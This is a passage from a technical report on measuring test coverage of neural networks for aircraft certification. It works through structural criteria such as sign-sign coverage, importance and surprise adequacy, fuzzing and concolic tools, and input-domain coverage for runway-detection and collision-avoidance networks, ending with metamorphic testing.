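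A neuron's value is a number rather than true or false, so Sun and colleagues define two kinds of change. A sign change occurs when the neuron's sum before ReLU moves between negative and non-negative, which switches the neuron off or on. A value change is any difference that the developer considers significant, such as a doubling. Combining the two kinds of change gives four criteria, each of which compares a pair of tests.

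| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Changes sign | Keep their signs | Changes sign |
| Value-sign | Changes value, keeps its sign | Keep their signs | Changes sign |
| Sign-value | Changes sign | Keep their signs | Changes value, keeps its sign |
| Value-value | Changes value, keeps its sign | Keep their signs | Changes value, keeps its sign |

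If O is the set of all condition–decision pairs, the score for criterion f is:

M_f(T) = |{(a, b) in O : f holds for (a, b) on some two tests in T}| / |O|

To apply sign-sign coverage to the example network, it needs a neuron in the next layer. Let d = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 0.5), which creates the pairs (h₁, d), (h₂, d) and (h₃, d). The three tests that achieved full neuron coverage leave d switched on every time, so their sign-sign coverage of these pairs is 0 of 3. Four other tests give the following sums before ReLU:

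| Test (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Tests (0.8, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2) cover the pair (h₃, d). Neuron h₃ switches off while h₁ and h₂ keep exactly the same values, and d switches off as a result. This is very close to what MC/DC does for a logical expression.

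Tests (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.6) cover (h₁, d), although h₁ does not cause the change in d. The sum for h₁ rises from −0.7 to 0, which counts as switching on, while h₂ and h₃ keep their signs and d switches off. But h₁ sends an output of zero to d in both tests. The change in d comes from h₂, whose output falls from 0.7 to 0 without a change of sign. Sign-sign coverage allows this because it fixes only the signs of the other neurons, whereas MC/DC fixes the other conditions themselves.

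The first worked example in Sun and colleagues' paper has the same problem. The decision neuron's sum falls from 0.8 on the first input to −14 on the second. The neuron credited with the change accounts for a fall of 0.8, which alone would leave the sum at zero and the decision neuron still on. The other 14 comes from a neuron whose output rose from 0 to 2, which the criterion treats as unchanged because both values are non-negative. A covered pair therefore does not prove that one neuron independently affected another.

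The value criteria depend on what the developer counts as a significant change. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow fivefold for value-value coverage. They acknowledge that these choices were experimental. To save time, they did not specify how much the condition neuron's value had to change.

The number of pairs grows with the product of neighbouring layer sizes, so two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million pairs between them. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 version of the work by Sun, Huang and colleagues, tests a shortcut that keeps only the ten strongest incoming connections of each decision neuron. The shortcut gave broadly similar coverage to the full set. Sign-sign coverage on ten small digit-reading networks ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and pairs deeper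 in a network could be harder to cover.

Sun and colleagues tested DeepCover on fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives every output of the layer before, and on convolutional networks, a common design for images in which each neuron examines a small patch. Sekhon therefore describes DeepCover too narrowly in objecting that it assumes a fully connected network. Sekhon also objects that it assumes a feedforward network, in which signals travel one way. This objection holds for recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next. Developers have built separate tools for recurrent networks, including DeepCruiser and TestRNN.

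Sekhon also argues that a criterion should cover combinations of neurons within a layer. For each set of two neurons from one layer and one from the next, her criterion requires tests to produce every on/off combination for each pair in the set. On average across three digit-recognition networks, ten random tests achieved 8.9% coverage by this criterion and 30.5% neuron coverage. After a guided search with 550 inputs, the figures were 31% and 98.5%.

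A low score can mean that the tests are weak or that some targets are impossible to reach. In the example network, no test can make h₁ and h₂ both give a positive output, because x₁ and x₂ cannot each be larger than the other.

### Paths and important neurons

Path criteria follow activity through several layers. The strictest version, which Sun and colleagues call safety coverage, groups inputs by the complete pattern of neurons that they switch on and off:

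S(T) = patterns that T produced / patterns that some input can produce

Sun and colleagues compare full safety coverage to running every possible path through an ordinary program. If a sum of zero counts as on, the three first-layer neurons in the example can produce six patterns, and the original three tests produce half of them. A network with 268 neurons has 2²⁶⁸ conceivable patterns, a number with 81 digits. Many of those patterns cannot occur, but working out which ones is a hard problem. Full safety coverage is out of reach for networks of practical size.

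DeepPath takes a less exhaustive approach. According to Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, it treats the network as a graph of neurons and weighted connections and defines several criteria over the paths through it. If P is the chosen set of paths, such a criterion has the general form:

Path coverage(T) = |{p in P : some x in T produces the required activity along p}| / |P|

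The targets still multiply quickly. Three successive fully connected layers of 100 neurons contain a million paths that pass through one neuron in each.

Gerasimou and colleagues reduce the number by testing only the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions. Their tool, DeepImportance, takes in a trained network, its training data and the tests to score. It starts from the network's output for a training example and works backwards, sharing out credit at each layer. Neuron j in layer i receives this much relevance:

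Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ [φ(x, nᵢⱼ)wᵢⱼₖ / (Σⱼ φ(x, nᵢⱼ)wᵢⱼₖ + ε)] Rᵢ₊₁,ₖ

Here wᵢⱼₖ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k in the next layer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If neuron k has a relevance of 1 and two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to it, they get about 0.75 and 0.25 of that relevance.

DeepImportance adds up these amounts over the training data and selects the m neurons with the highest totals in a chosen layer. It then sorts each selected neuron's training outputs into clusters of similar values, using a statistical measure to choose how many clusters fit best. The targets are all the possible combinations of one cluster per neuron:

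IDC(T) = cluster combinations that T reached / all cluster combinations

The tool assigns each test to the nearest combination of clusters, so each test can cover only one combination. Six neurons with two clusters each give 64 combinations. Using all 84 neurons in the second-to-last layer of LeNet-5 would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵, so m, the number of neurons used, has to stay small.

The score depends heavily on m, the number of neurons treated as important. For LeNet-4, another digit reader, Gerasimou and colleagues report that the same test set scored 65.8% with six important neurons and 18.1% with ten. Engineers can use importance to decide which neurons to examine first, but a target of, say, 80% means nothing until someone has justified the choice of layer and the number of neurons.

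### Surprise adequacy and NLC

Surprise adequacy measures how much the network's response to a test differs from its responses to the training data. Kim and colleagues introduced it in the SADL framework because they considered earlier criteria too coarse to capture subtle behaviour. SADL takes a network, its training data and a set of tests. For each input x, it records the outputs of a chosen layer as a list of numbers, a(x). The measure has two versions.

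Likelihood-based surprise is high when few training examples produced similar outputs:

LSA(x) = −ln[(1/m) Σᵢ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))]

The sum runs over m training examples, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two lists match.

Distance-based surprise applies to networks that sort inputs into classes:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(xₐ)‖ / ‖a(xₐ) − a(x_b)‖

Here xₐ is the training example, from the class the network assigned to x, whose response is most similar to that of x, and x_b is the example from any other class that is closest to xₐ. If x lies 2 units from xₐ, and xₐ lies 4 units from x_b, the surprise is 0.5. A value above 1 means that x is further from the nearest example of its assigned class than that example is from another class. A network that estimates the distance to a runway has no classes, so only the likelihood version applies to it directly.

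To turn surprise into coverage, the tester chooses an upper limit, divides the range from zero to that limit into equal buckets, and counts the buckets that contain a test:

SC(T) = buckets reached / all buckets

For their comparison, Gerasimou and colleagues used 1,000 buckets, with upper limits of 2,000 for likelihood and 2 for distance. Tests above these limits do not count towards coverage, however unusual they are. The individual surprise values may be more useful to an applicant than the coverage total, since they show which tests the training data represent poorly. An engineer can then check whether those tests fall within the ODD.

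NLC, which Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed in 2023, does away with thresholds, sections and buckets. It takes in a network and a set of tests, and measures how the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. For each layer l, it computes the covariance matrix Cov_l, a table with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of every two neurons elsewhere. The score adds up the sizes of the entries:

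NLC(T) = Σ_l (1/c_l) Σᵢ,ⱼ |Cov_l(i, j)|

The constant c_l adjusts for the size of the layer. In the example network, the first three tests give each neuron a variance of 2/9 and each pair of neurons a covariance of −1/9. The absolute values of the nine entries of the covariance matrix add up to about 1.33 before the adjustment, and adding the test (1.5, 0) raises the total to about 1.38.

Because NLC considers neurons together, it can distinguish tests that look identical when a criterion scores each neuron separately. Its score has no maximum, so it can't be expressed as a percentage. A tester can use it to compare two test sets or guide a search, but would need another basis for deciding when to stop testing.

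### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of altered inputs. In the coverage-guided form, the score from each run decides which inputs to alter next. Guo and colleagues describe a general workflow that most tools follow in some version:

1. Start with a collection of valid inputs, called seeds.
2. Pick a seed and change it slightly, for example by adding noise or altering the contrast.
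3. Discard the result if the change is so large that the correct answer may no longer be the same.
4. Run the network on the new input and record the activity of its neurons.
5. Save the input as a failure if the network's answer breaks the tester's rule.
6. Add the input to the seeds if it reached a new coverage target.
7. Repeat until the score reaches a set level or time runs out.

Suppose the seeds are the example network's original three tests and the tool changes (1, 0) to (0.7, 0), so that neuron h₁ outputs 0.7. Under four-section coverage, this output falls in a new section, so the tool adds the input to the seeds and can make further changes to it. The tool would discard the same input under neuron coverage, because all three neurons have already responded. The criterion therefore determines which inputs the tool builds on, as well as how the tester scores the search.

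DeepHunter takes a trained network and seeds, and its user can choose among several criteria, including those from DeepGauge. It aims to alter images without changing their meaning. Li and colleagues give a rule for doing this in step 3. If the number of altered pixels is less than a share α of the image, each may change by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than β times its full range of 255. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, up to 15 pixels of a 784-pixel digit could change completely, or all of them could change by up to 51. The rule assumes that such changes do not alter the correct answer. An engineer would have to confirm this for each use, because a distant aircraft might occupy only 15 pixels.

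TensorFuzz works on networks built with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. It adds noise to inputs and uses a different test for new coverage, measuring the distance from each input's list of neuron outputs to the nearest list already stored. If the distance exceeds a user-set limit, the input counts as new. The response to (0.7, 0) is 0.3 away from the nearest stored response, so TensorFuzz would keep the input with a limit of 0.2 and discard it with a limit of 0.5. The tool reports the failures it found and the number of distinct responses it stored, but not a coverage percentage, because there is no fixed total of possible responses.

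The search method can affect a score as much as the criterion does. A single test puts a neuron's output either inside its recorded range or outside it, so effort spent on multisection coverage does little for boundary coverage. Li and colleagues treat the criteria as separate goals and make the tool less likely to pick seeds it has already used often. They report that coverage rose by about 12% on VGG16, a large image classifier, and about 40% on the LeNet digit readers. When a fuzzer fails to reach a target, the cause may be the search method, or the target may be impossible to reach.

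### Concolic testing

Concolic testing, named for "concrete" and "symbolic", can sometimes determine which it is. The tool runs the network on a real input, then writes equations for a nearby input that would reach a chosen target. Sun and colleagues used DeepConcolic, the public code for this approach, to generate pairs of tests for their four criteria.

The method works because a ReLU network becomes linear once the tool fixes which neurons are on and which are off. Each neuron then outputs its sum unchanged if it is on, or zero if it is off. Standard software can quickly solve the resulting linear equations through linear programming, which finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints.

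Take (0.8, 0.4) as the starting test in the example network, with the pair (h₃, d) as the target. The new input has to meet four constraints:

- h₁ stays on: x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0
- h₂ stays off: x₂ − x₁ < 0
- h₃ switches off: x₁ + x₂ − 1 < 0
- d switches off: (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 < 0

Among the inputs that satisfy all four, the solver looks for the one closest to the starting test, measured by the larger of the changes to its two values. The closest solution lies just past (0.7, 0.3). For example, (0.69, 0.29) switches off both h₃ and d and leaves h₁ at 0.4. Neither value has changed by more than 0.11, so the tool has found a closer partner than the (0.6, 0.2) in the earlier table.

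If no input satisfies the constraints, the solver reports this. The result is valuable because it proves that the target is impossible for the chosen pattern of neurons, though a different pattern might still reach it. A fuzzer's failure to find a test does not prove that the target is impossible.

Linear programming does not work with very large networks or with activation functions that produce smooth curves, such as sigmoid and tanh. For these cases, Sun and colleagues offer a gradient-based search that starts from an input in the data set and an altered copy of it. If the wrong neurons have changed, the search moves the copy closer to the original, and if too little has changed, it moves the copy further away. The search may reach its fixed limit on steps without finding a suitable input, even when one exists.

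### Deciding whether the network passed

None of the coverage formulas above includes the correct answer, so a network could give the wrong answer to every test and still score 100%. Sun and colleagues state that their own criteria do not consider expected outputs. Structural coverage under DO-178C, by contrast, counts only code whose behaviour someone checked.

The frameworks use oracles that don't require people to label each new input by hand. DeepXplore treats disagreement between networks as a sign that at least one is probably wrong, but this doesn't show which one. Sekhon found that this rule missed errors that all the networks shared and flagged some correct answers as faults. She also notes that one team may build every network by the same methods and repeat the same mistakes. An applicant with only one network for a function would have to train more networks before using the tool.

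Sun and colleagues instead count a test as passed if its input is close to a correctly labelled input and the network gives both the same label. The tester decides how close the two must be. This works as a robustness check, since a tiny change to an image should rarely change what it shows, but it cannot detect a mistake that the network makes on both images.

For an aircraft function, the applicant could replace these oracles with limits taken from requirements. If a requirement allowed a runway network a 5% error in its distance estimate, a fuzzer could generate images in a simulator, where the true distance is known, and save each one for which the network's error exceeded the limit. Tests would pass or fail based on the requirement, and coverage would only guide the search. This fits the need for tests traced to requirements far better than checking for disagreement between networks.

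### What is available, and for which networks

The tools come from research groups, and their published versions are mostly several years old.

| Framework | Criterion | Networks supported | Release status | Version or date on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Neuron coverage | Feedforward, including convolutional | Public code | 2017, for TensorFlow 1.0.1 and Keras 2.0.3 |
| DeepGauge | Multisection, boundary, strong-activation and top-k | Feedforward, including convolutional | Implementation included with DeepImportance | 2018 (criteria), 2020 (that implementation) |
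| DeepCover and DeepConcolic | Four criteria based on MC/DC | Feedforward, including convolutional; ReLU only for linear programming | Public code | 2019 |
| SADL | Surprise coverage | Feedforward; classifiers only for the distance version | Implementation included with DeepImportance | 2020 (that implementation) |
| DeepImportance | Importance-driven coverage | Feedforward, including convolutional | Open-source prototype | 2020, for TensorFlow 1.10.1 and Keras 2.2.2 |
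| DeepHunter | Choice of several criteria | Feedforward, including convolutional | Research prototype | 2019 |
| TensorFuzz | Distance to nearest stored response | Networks built in TensorFlow | Open source | 2019 |
| NLC | Covariance within each layer | Networks built in PyTorch | Public research code | 2023 |

The last column gives the publication dates of papers and software, which do not show whether anyone still maintains the code. DeepXplore and DeepImportance both rely on TensorFlow 1, which Google replaced with version 2 in 2019. To use either tool today, a team would have to preserve the old software or adapt the code, then show that the tool's results were still correct.

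Under DO-330, a tool that only measures coverage would probably fall under one of the less demanding qualification levels. A stricter level would be easier to justify if developers retrained the network on inputs the tool generated.

Applicants would also need scores for the version of the network installed on the aircraft, where rounding may have reduced some weak neuron outputs to zero. These tools read neuron outputs from the software that developers use to train the network, and an aircraft computer may not make those outputs available. The applicant would then need either a way to record them or evidence that the trained and installed versions respond alike.

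## Testing frameworks that measure the range of inputs

Testers can also measure coverage of a network's inputs without examining its internals. Input coverage is the share of the intended range of inputs or operating conditions that a test set represents. For an aircraft function, that range is the ODD, which EASA already asks applicants to cover in its data objectives. An input coverage score depends on the test set, not the network, so it remains valid when developers convert the network to run on the aircraft, though engineers must rerun the tests on the converted version.

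### From a landing approach to a list of factors

Engineers have to turn an ODD's written description into factors with values before they can count anything. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, defined such factors for a network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's nose camera. Three of their factors give the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and three give the direction it is pointing. They applied the ODD to LARD, an open collection of runway images. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, built a second version with different ranges.

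| Factor | 2024 range | 2026 range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) from the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km from the runway threshold |
| Vertical angle of the path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle of the path | 4° either side | 3° either side |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | 10° either side | 24° either side, narrowing to 18.5° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |
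| Roll (bank) | 10° either side | 30° either side, narrowing to 10° |

The network has the same task in both columns, but a test set that fully covered the 2024 ranges would contain no images from an aircraft banked at 20°, which the 2026 ranges allow at long distance. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the table of ranges used to calculate it.

Because the network receives pixels rather than angles, Cappi and colleagues also translate the ODD into image properties. Geometry determines where the runway can appear in the image and how large it looks, while weather is described by contrast and brightness. Experts then sort visual features by how much they should matter. The runway's shape and main markings are essential to recognising it. Tyre marks may help, but a network should be able to recognise the runway without them, and the colour of the surrounding fields should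 make no difference.

Werner records the result as a table that people and software can read. Each row lists an attribute, the values the system must handle or must never encounter, the expected distribution of those values and, where possible, the sensor that supplies them. The sensor matters because each type of sensor introduces its own errors into the data.

EASA's terms can confuse readers who know the ODD from road vehicles. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) explains that EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "ODD" for those of the machine learning component alone. The component's ODD can be wider than the system's domain, which lets developers train the network on conditions just outside that domain. Bougacha and colleagues label images of such conditions separately, as an "extended" ODD, so a tester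 can leave them out when measuring coverage of the ODD itself.

### Linking each image to a requirement

A requirement such as "find the runway throughout the approach" applies to every image in the test set, so linking each image to that requirement would not justify including any particular image. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) proposes an intermediate document between the requirements and the images, called a domain coverage model, which divides the domain into parts. The engineer links each image to a part and each part to a requirement.

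For the runway network, one part might be "4.5 to 6 km out, left of the centreline, banked". Tests are missing if no image belongs to that part, while an image that belongs to no part is data that no requirement calls for. Tracing catches the same two failures in conventional software, and the second is common. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compares 12,212 training images with a landing ODD modelled on that of Cappi and colleagues. Only 7,868 (about 64%) were inside it, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

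### Filling the gaps with simulated images

Developers cannot fly an aircraft into every part of an ODD that lacks images, so most runway images come from simulators. Bougacha and colleagues divide the approach into three segments by distance and draw ten random positions and orientations in each, which gives 30 images per runway. They use the same list to generate images from three satellite photograph sources (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). The software sets the camera's position, so it can calculate where the runway's corners should appear and label every image automatically.

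The labels can be no more accurate than the map they are based on. The same coordinates can mark points a few metres apart in two sources, which is enough to make a label unusable, so the team measured the runway corners separately in each source.

With about 980 runways, five sources should have produced nearly 150,000 images, but only about 110,000 passed quality control. Some were rejected because the camera was inside a hillside, and others because the satellite photographs showed smeared or missing markings. These losses are unlikely to be random, since approaches near mountains probably lose more images than approaches over plains. Engineers should therefore measure coverage after cleaning the data.

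A simulator's limits can also narrow the ODD. Cappi and colleagues began with Google Earth Studio, which could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted their ODD to clear daylight. Testing all of that ODD would still leave fog, rain and darkness untested, and the aircraft would need some other safeguard to keep the network from being used in those conditions. The team later added Flight Simulator, which can render weather, but Bougacha and colleagues kept the restriction to clear conditions, partly because some of their five sources cannot show anything else.

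Simulated images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network. Cappi and colleagues plotted where the runway appeared and found that it sat slightly towards the bottom right in the real images, apparently because of the cameras' positions in the cockpits. Such a plot will not reveal subtler differences in glare, texture or sensor noise. The team accepts that developers must justify and check synthetic images before using them as evidence, but leaves this to future work.

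Using several image sources partly addresses this problem. If a network misses a runway in one source but detects it from the same position in the other four, the rendering is a likely cause. But if none of the five reproduces the glare on a scratched windscreen, consistent results across them don't show whether the network can handle that glare.

### Sixteen tests for 1,024 combinations

Failures often depend on several conditions at once, so testers also count combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a data set:

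CCₜ(T) = combinations of t values that appear in T / all valid combinations of t values

With t = 2, this is pairwise coverage. Engineers first have to cut continuous factors, such as distance, into intervals.

Suppose a landing ODD has five factors (distance, sun, runway surface, haze and terrain) with four values each. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. There are ten ways to choose two of the five factors, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 160 pairs.

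Each test contains ten pairs, one for each choice of two factors, so sixteen tests can cover at most 160 pairs. The set below covers all 160. The row gives the distance, the column gives the sun, and the three digits in each cell give the surface, haze and terrain.

| | Sun 1 | Sun 2 | Sun 3 | Sun 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 1 | 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 | 3 4 2 | 4 2 3 |
| Distance 2 | 2 2 2 | 1 4 3 | 4 3 1 | 3 1 4 |
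| Distance 3 | 3 3 3 | 4 1 2 | 1 2 4 | 2 4 1 |
| Distance 4 | 4 4 4 | 3 2 1 | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 |

For any two factors, each combination of their values appears in exactly one of the 16 tests. Pairwise coverage is therefore 100%, although the tests include only 1.6% of the possible combinations of all the factors.

Suppose value 4 means the closest distance, a low sun straight ahead and a wet surface, respectively, for the three inputs, and the network fails to detect the runway markings in the glare only when all three occur together. All 16 tests pass and miss this fault because none of them combines the three conditions. The test with the closest distance and the low sun (bottom right) has a dry surface (value 1), the test with the closest distance and a wet surface (bottom left) has a different sun position, and the only test with both the low sun and a wet surface (top right) is at the farthest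 distance.

There are 640 combinations of three values, and these tests include 160 of them. They would therefore miss three-quarters of the possible faults that depend on one particular combination of three values. Covering larger combinations takes many more tests:

| Values combined | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests needed | Share of the 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 640 | 64 | 6.3% |
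| 4 | 1,280 | 256 | 25% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |

An applicant could not assume that the usual argument for testing only small combinations of inputs, that most faults involve few inputs, applies to an image network. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures, though it notes that a fault may depend on more factors than the tests combine. The 90% figure comes from software in general, where a line of code typically checks only a few inputs, whereas an image network combines thousands of pixels to produce each output.

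*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a related measure, set-difference coverage, which is the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another. If recorded flights contain 150 of the 160 pairs and the tests lack 12 of those 150, the difference is 8%. An engineer would probably add tests for those 12 pairs first, because aircraft have already met those conditions.

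### Full coverage for a collision avoidance network

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) requires at least one test in every full combination of intervals, after removing combinations that cannot occur or do not matter. This is a stricter target than covering pairs. The paper's example is VerticalCAS, an experimental network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

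VerticalCAS has five inputs: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest and the previous advice. Dividing these inputs into the chosen intervals produces 55,296,000 combinations. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice at one value each cuts this to 192,000, but the tests would then miss any fault that appears only when the other aircraft climbs or only after a particular piece of advice.

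Two further rules reduce the number to 76,416. One removes height differences too large to close in the time left. If the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, the largest difference that matters is:

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

Here τ is the time in seconds until the aircraft are closest, and 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near collision. With ten seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet. Aircraft farther apart than that cannot come within 100 feet of each other in time, whatever the network advises, so it is safe to leave those cases out.

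The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Stefani and colleagues consider these non-critical, but that is true only if the network gives sensible advice. If an aircraft is descending away from another one above it and the network wrongly tells the pilot to climb, the advice could create a conflict, and the reduced test set would not include this case. An applicant looking for unintended behaviour should probably keep these combinations.

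The team then measured the coverage of data from its earlier simulations. Nearly two million rows covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising because those simulations were not designed for coverage, but it shows that a data set's size is a poor guide to its range. The method also lists every missing combination, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

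It is unclear how much of this EASA would require. In a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) read EASA's objective LM-16 as anticipating pairwise coverage. For the three inputs that vary here, that would mean covering 11,120 pairs, which 6,000 well-chosen tests might do. Under either standard, a combination counts as covered if it has at least one data point. The team acknowledges that this shows only that the combination was tested, not that the network behaved correctly.

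### When the proportions are wrong

Data can reach nearly every interval and still give a misleading picture of normal operation. The companion paper tests for this by comparing the data on each factor with a target distribution. One of its measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the share of cases that should fall in interval x, and Q(x) is the share that actually do. Suppose half of all landings should be in daylight and half at dusk, but 90% of the test images show daylight and 10% show dusk. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. Stefani and colleagues rate a D below 0.15 as good and a D of 0.5 or more as a failure. They chose these limits themselves because EASA sets none.

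In the team's collision avoidance data, the values for height difference covered about 90% of the intervals, but their divergence from the target distribution was 1.04. Most values were within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target distribution was spread widely over 2,800 feet either way. The same data scored well on a second measure, Cramér's V. The results differ partly because the divergence penalises empty intervals heavily, so the team requires data in every interval before trusting either score.

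The chi-squared test, a standard statistical test that EASA suggests for this purpose, was less useful because, with so much data, it flagged even trivial differences. It rejected one factor that matched its target almost perfectly.

These verdicts all depend on the target distribution. The team based its targets on expert judgement and accepts that its target for height was probably too broad, since real encounters cluster near small height differences. The failure may therefore be due more to the target than to the data. Records of real flights would provide a better target.

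### Factors that nobody listed

Measuring how much of a list the tests cover does not show whether the list is complete. In Werner's tables, an omitted attribute is assumed to have no effect, and developers have to validate that assumption later. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can enumerate every situation, and argues that an ODD is too complex for the tree diagrams that car makers use to divide inputs into classes.

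Engineers can check coverage by starting from recorded data. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, describes two coverage questions: how much of the ODD the recorded data cover, and how much of the recorded data the listed categories cover. If 300 of 10,000 recorded approaches fit no category, engineers should look at those 300 first. This check can also miss problems, because an approach that fits under "night, dry, 3 km" may still contain the car park that confuses the network.

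Cappi and colleagues suggest learning from the network's mistakes. If it identifies a motorway as a runway, engineers can list the features that distinguish a motorway, such as cars and a central barrier, and test more images that contain them. Cappi and colleagues also recommend using tools that estimate which parts of an image influenced an answer. These tools might reveal a factor that should not have mattered, such as the colour of the fields. Both methods can extend the list of factors, but neither can show that it is complete.

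### Letting a network find the factors

Manifold coverage takes the factors from the data instead of from experts. A 1,024 by 1,024 picture has more than a million pixels, but almost every combination of pixel values is noise. Pictures of runways occupy a tiny region, called a manifold, within the set of all possible pictures, and far fewer than a million numbers may be enough to describe a position in it.

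To find those numbers, a developer trains an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the list. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt images resemble the originals. The tester then divides the range of each number into intervals, runs the test images through the encoder and counts the cells they reach:

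MC(T) = cells reached by T / all cells

Two numbers with four intervals each give 16 cells, so tests that reach 12 of them score 75%. Ten numbers would give more than a million cells, so a tester might instead count pairs of intervals from different numbers, of which there are only 720. The decoder can also produce an image for an empty cell, but someone then has to decide whether the image is realistic and what the right answer is.

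An autoencoder can pick up variation that no expert thought to list, but gaps in its training data limit what it can represent. If that data contains no fog, the autoencoder may give a foggy approach much the same numbers as a clear one, and the tests will appear to cover everything. Testers can guard against this by comparing each image with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. If the fog disappears in the reconstruction, the large difference between the two is a warning that the encoder does not represent that image properly. This check works only on images someone has collected, so it cannot reveal the gap if the tests contain no fog either.

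The cells also have no descriptive names. An engineer can trace "wet runway, low sun" to a requirement, but not a cell identified only as "third interval of the seventh number". For an aircraft function, manifold coverage is therefore better for finding gaps in a list of factors than for replacing the list.

### Choosing tests that differ

Diversity measures do without cells and score how different the tests are from one another. One version, geometric diversity, uses an existing image network to turn each test into a list of features, scales every list to the same length and places the lists in a matrix V, one per row. The score is:

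GD(T) = det(VVᵀ)

The determinant, det, measures how much space the lists span. For two test images whose lists are separated by an angle θ, it equals sin²θ. Two identical images score 0, two images 30° apart score 0.25, and two images 90° apart, with nothing in common, score 1.

Measuring the range of inputs is useful when labels are expensive, as Guo and colleagues report they often are. A developer with 50,000 unlabelled images and the budget to label 500 can choose a varied 500 and avoid paying to label near-copies. Cappi and colleagues describe a similar problem in simulated data, where thousands of images of one runway would come from nearly identical positions.

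A test set can score high on diversity without covering the full range of inputs. For example, it may contain runways on five continents but no image taken at dusk. Corrupted images also raise the score because they resemble nothing else, so engineers have to remove images outside the operational design domain (ODD) first. The measure has no threshold for deciding when testing can stop.

### Checking answers without knowing them

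None of these measures supplies the correct answer to a test, and unlabelled photographs from real flights don't include it either. Metamorphic testing doesn't need the correct answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the network's answer, runs the network on both versions and checks whether the two answers have the expected relation.

DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues published in 2018, applied this to networks that steer cars. It altered road photographs by changing the brightness, rotating the image slightly or adding artificial rain and fog, and used neuron coverage to guide the choice of changes. The right steering angle should stay nearly the same, so DeepTest reported a failure when the two angles differed too much. In symbols, a test passed if:

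(θ′ − θ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ and θ′ are the steering angles before and after the change, MSE is the network's average squared error on the original photographs, and the tester chooses λ. A less accurate network gets a looser limit. Setting the limit from a requirement would avoid this drawback.

Mirroring an image provides a simple relation for testing a network that locates runways. Suppose the image is 1,024 pixels wide and the network places the runway between pixels 300 and 420, counting from the left. In the mirrored image, the runway should lie between 604 and 724, and any estimate of its distance should be unchanged. If the network instead outputs 650 to 770, at least one of its two outputs is wrong. The test can detect this error without anyone labelling either image.

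A network that makes a consistent error can still pass. If it overestimates every distance by 20%, the two distances agree. If it reports that the runway is centred on pixel 512 in every picture, it always passes the mirror test on position. Engineers can add relations that catch such faults. For instance, shifting the picture 100 pixels to the right should move the reported runway position by 100 pixels, so a network that always reports 512 would fail.

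A metamorphic relation may itself be false. Mirroring an image reverses the number painted on the runway, which is harmless if the network only has to find the runway but not if it has to read the number. Under the rules of the air, two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right, so a correct collision avoidance network could fail a test that expects its advised turn to switch sides when the other aircraft approaches from the left instead of the right. An engineer who wants to use a metamorphic relation as evidence should therefore derive it from a requirement and have someone else review it, like any other expected result.

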